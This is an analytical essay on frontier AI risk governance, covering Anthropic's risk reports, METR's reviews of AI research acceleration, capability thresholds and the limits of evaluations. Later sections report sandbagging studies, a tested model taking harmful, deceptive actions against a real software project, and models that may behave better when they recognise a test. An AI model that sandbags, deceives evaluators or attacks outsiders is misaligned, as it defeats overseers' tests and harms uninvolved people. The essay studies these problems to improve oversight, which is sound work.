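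Reviewers have sometimes disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic agreed to revise it. However, the company has had considerable control over the reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

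### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR had much more access when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic worries about this because a model that helps build its successor could make every other danger arrive sooner. Under its policy, one way to reach the threshold is for progress in AI capabilities to double for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

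Doubling here means making two years' normal progress in one. In the policy's example, better algorithms and more computing power normally improve a model's effective scale 9-fold in a year, so doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold (9 × 9) improvement in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough to double progress, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to run. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates very roughly that doubling progress might require researchers to work about ten times as fast.

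In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from the company's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, the gap between 1.97 and 2 is the difference between a 76-fold and an 81-fold improvement, which is far too small for anyone to measure.

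METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said that the public report understated the acceleration. METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, but did not conclude that Anthropic had been wrong about this. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

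The public statement may therefore have been true, but the knowledge norm still counts against it. Anthropic would hardly have written "the factor is not yet 2, but it may plausibly be more than 2", which sounds almost as odd as "the forklift is safe, but I don't know that it is". Lackey's rule is less strict, since a company that thinks the factor is more likely than not below 2 might reasonably believe that it is. "Probably a little below 2, and possibly above it" would have satisfied both rules and given readers more information.

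METR also studied the pace of research up to late October. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their main statistical analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's subjective estimate was that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October.

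Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, replied in a post reported by AP (2026) that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He accepted that the redactions made the assessment harder to check, but argued that the details could help other laboratories speed up too.

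On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Four days earlier, Cotra had argued that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted evidence.

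Including expectations makes sense because a developer that waited until it knew progress had doubled would find out late. Benchmark scores reflect the pace of research when people built the models, not the current pace. Zinner notes that Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had failed to identify an acceleration until after it had happened. But expectations are harder for outsiders to assess, and METR's list of redacted material includes forecasts for future models.

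As in *Edwards*, much depends on which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and Anthropic's rule for such cases also differs from the one it applied to Claude Opus 4. In 2025 the company had to add safeguards unless it could determine that a model was far enough below the threshold. Under the 2026 policy, it considers the research threshold met if it determines that progress has doubled or will double. When METR found in November that crossing the threshold by July was plausible, the old rule would have required precautions, but the new one did not clearly require them.

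Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop, though it remains free to pause. The company plans to record all its critical AI development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour. It also plans to pursue ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically and publish the findings for outside review. It says it cannot commit to following alone the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, such as protecting models against malicious insiders.

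### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe acceptable risk

Anthropic's main American competitors also let a capability threshold trigger safeguards and then judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

| Company | Trigger | Test for going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Capability or usage thresholds | Benefits justify the risks |
| OpenAI (2025) | "High" or "Critical" capability | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
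| Google DeepMind (2025) | "Critical Capability Levels" | A safety case showing that risks are at "manageable levels" |

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It quantifies the harm but not its probability, so a 1 in 100 chance of killing thousands and a 1 in a million chance could both be "sufficiently" small, depending on who decides. Google DeepMind described its test when it updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. It applies the test to external launches that reach a critical level and to some large internal uses.

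OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its reasoning is similar to Anthropic's and has the same weakness when used to judge how dangerous a particular model is.

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices from across the twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the frameworks stated a quantitative risk tolerance, a numerical limit on the risk the company would accept. Most also did not specify the capabilities at which the company would pause development, or include a systematic search for unknown risks.

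The scores predate Anthropic's rewrite. They measure what companies have written, so they don't show that a company with 35% is safer than one with 8%. A company could improve its score by publishing a numerical tolerance it couldn't test. Still, without a stated tolerance, outsiders can't easily say that a developer accepted too much risk.

### Why developers measure capability instead of risk

A capability threshold is the level of ability beyond which a model needs more protection, while a risk threshold is the highest acceptable likelihood of a given harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung call risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

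Suppose a developer wants its model to add no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a biological attack that kills thousands. It estimates that 20 people a year will seriously attempt one, and that a model at the capability threshold would raise each person's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 10 in 100,000. If its safeguards stop 95% of them from getting this help, and their attempts are independent, the added risk is approximately:

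20 × (9/100,000) × 0.05 = 9/100,000

This is just within the limit. If 40 people try, or if the safeguards stop only 90%, the figure is nearly twice as high and the model fails. The developer can test what the model knows and, to some extent, how well the safeguards work. It has very little evidence about how many people want to carry out such an attack, or how likely they would be to succeed without AI. Capability thresholds let the developer avoid estimating these figures for every release, but whoever chose the thresholds must have made assumptions about them.

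A numerical limit on the risk of catastrophe would at least make those assumptions explicit. People could object that 1 in 10,000 was too high, or that the developer had counted too few attackers. They could also compare AI with other industries, such as the chemical plants for which HSE set its limit of 1 in 5,000 a year. A government could also choose the number, which seems more appropriate than leaving it to the company that profits from the release. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators should ultimately define risk thresholds.

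The usual objection is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough. A developer under pressure to release could adjust each of the many uncertain inputs slightly until the estimate met the limit, and the result would look more scientific than it was. The same problem makes it hard to apply ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") to frontier AI. Airliner regulators faced it too and chose not to assign a probability to software errors.

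Limiting each developer's risk also wouldn't control the total. If ten developers each accept an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, the combined chance is about 1 in 1,000. British regulators dealt with this for Concorde by choosing an acceptable total and dividing it among 100 possible failures. No one has the authority to divide a worldwide total among AI companies, so Anthropic's complaint that one company cannot control the overall risk has some merit. That is a reason for governments to agree on a total, but it doesn't justify companies publishing no figure.

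As a reasonable compromise, a developer could publish a numerical tolerance and the estimates behind each capability threshold, without basing release decisions on the calculation alone. HSE treats cost-benefit analysis in much the same way. Publishing these figures would let outsiders see which assumptions mattered most, and the developer would know what to investigate next.

### What evaluations can establish

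Capability thresholds help only if tests can show which side of the threshold a model is on. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. A model may fail at a problem it could solve because the testers prompted it badly or gave it the wrong tools.

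The confidence interval for the model that solved 55 of 100 laboratory problems accounts for chance in which problems were chosen, but not for the possibility that a better way of questioning the model would have raised its score to 75. Testing it on more problems would narrow the interval without ruling out that possibility.

Anthropic's experience supports the argument. In October 2024 it acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. It also admitted that it could not confidently predict how much further a model could grow before crossing a threshold. This fits Barnett and Thiergart's claim that evaluations cannot reliably forecast future capabilities.

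Later work is somewhat more hopeful. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team could not reliably identify which ones did. Methods that relied only on questions and answers failed against models that imitated a weaker model. But training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently brought out the hidden ability.

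So testers who can retrain a model may be able to measure its abilities even when they can't tell whether it was hiding them. Retraining gives a better upper estimate than questions alone, but not a true upper bound. Researchers had arranged for these models to hide their abilities, and a future model might resist retraining in ways these did not. For the most dangerous tasks, testers may also have no correct demonstration to use.

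Developers often need less than a true upper bound on what a model can do. If a skilled team with a large budget and full access can't get a model to help with a weapon, a small group with less skill, money and access probably can't either. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations can assess some risks of misuse when testers put in enough effort. The team's failure supports the claim that nobody with the same resources could make the model help using the methods known at the time. This claim is narrower than "the model cannot do this", but closer to something a tester could know. A wealthier attacker or a new method of questioning models could still succeed later.

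This reasoning doesn't extend to what a model does on its own initiative. In that case, how skilled the testers are compared with an attacker doesn't matter, because the model may behave differently when the testers are watching.

### Models that recognise a test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the main models in Anthropic's August risk report. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against cyberattacks were off. It took harmful and deceptive actions against a real software project unrelated to the test. The institute reported in October that no harm had resulted (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026).

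The institute then replayed the scenario many times. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although its answers to separate questions often described such an attack as harmful. This counts against the explanation that the model misbehaved only because it treated the scenario as having no real consequences. It also suggests that a model's answers about right and wrong are poor evidence of what it will do.

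Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may be better behaved in general, or they may behave better only when they recognise a test, and both could be partly true. The attack rate alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

The size of the problem depends on how often a model recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises 80% of tests. Testers will see it misbehave in 0.2 × 2%, or 0.4%, of tests. If the next version recognises 95% of tests and is otherwise identical, they will see it misbehave in 0.1%. It will appear to misbehave a quarter as often, even though it still misbehaves in 2% of real tasks.

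A clean record is also much weaker evidence than it seems. By the zero-failure rule, 3,000 tests without misbehaviour would put an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of misbehaviour. If the model recognised 95% of them as tests, only 150 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the bound rises to 3 in 150, or 2%. The forklift inspector had a similar problem when everyone on the test track wore a yellow vest, though a model, unlike a forklift, may behave more carefully because it recognises the test.

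Nobody knows how often models recognise tests, since a model can recognise one without saying so. Testers could look only at runs in which the model didn't mention being tested, but it may have recognised the test in some of those too. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Anthropic also warns in its policy that advanced AI systems might manipulate much of the evidence about their own safety, and calls for very high standards of evidence once they can.

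Developers can make tests harder for models to recognise by basing them on real work, and can monitor what models do in ordinary use, where there is no test to detect. Monitoring finds problems only after a model has started work, so it suits harms that people can notice and reverse. More realistic tests also risk affecting outsiders. The institute's test produced unusually direct evidence because the model could reach the real internet, but that access also meant the test affected a software project whose maintainer had never agreed to take part.
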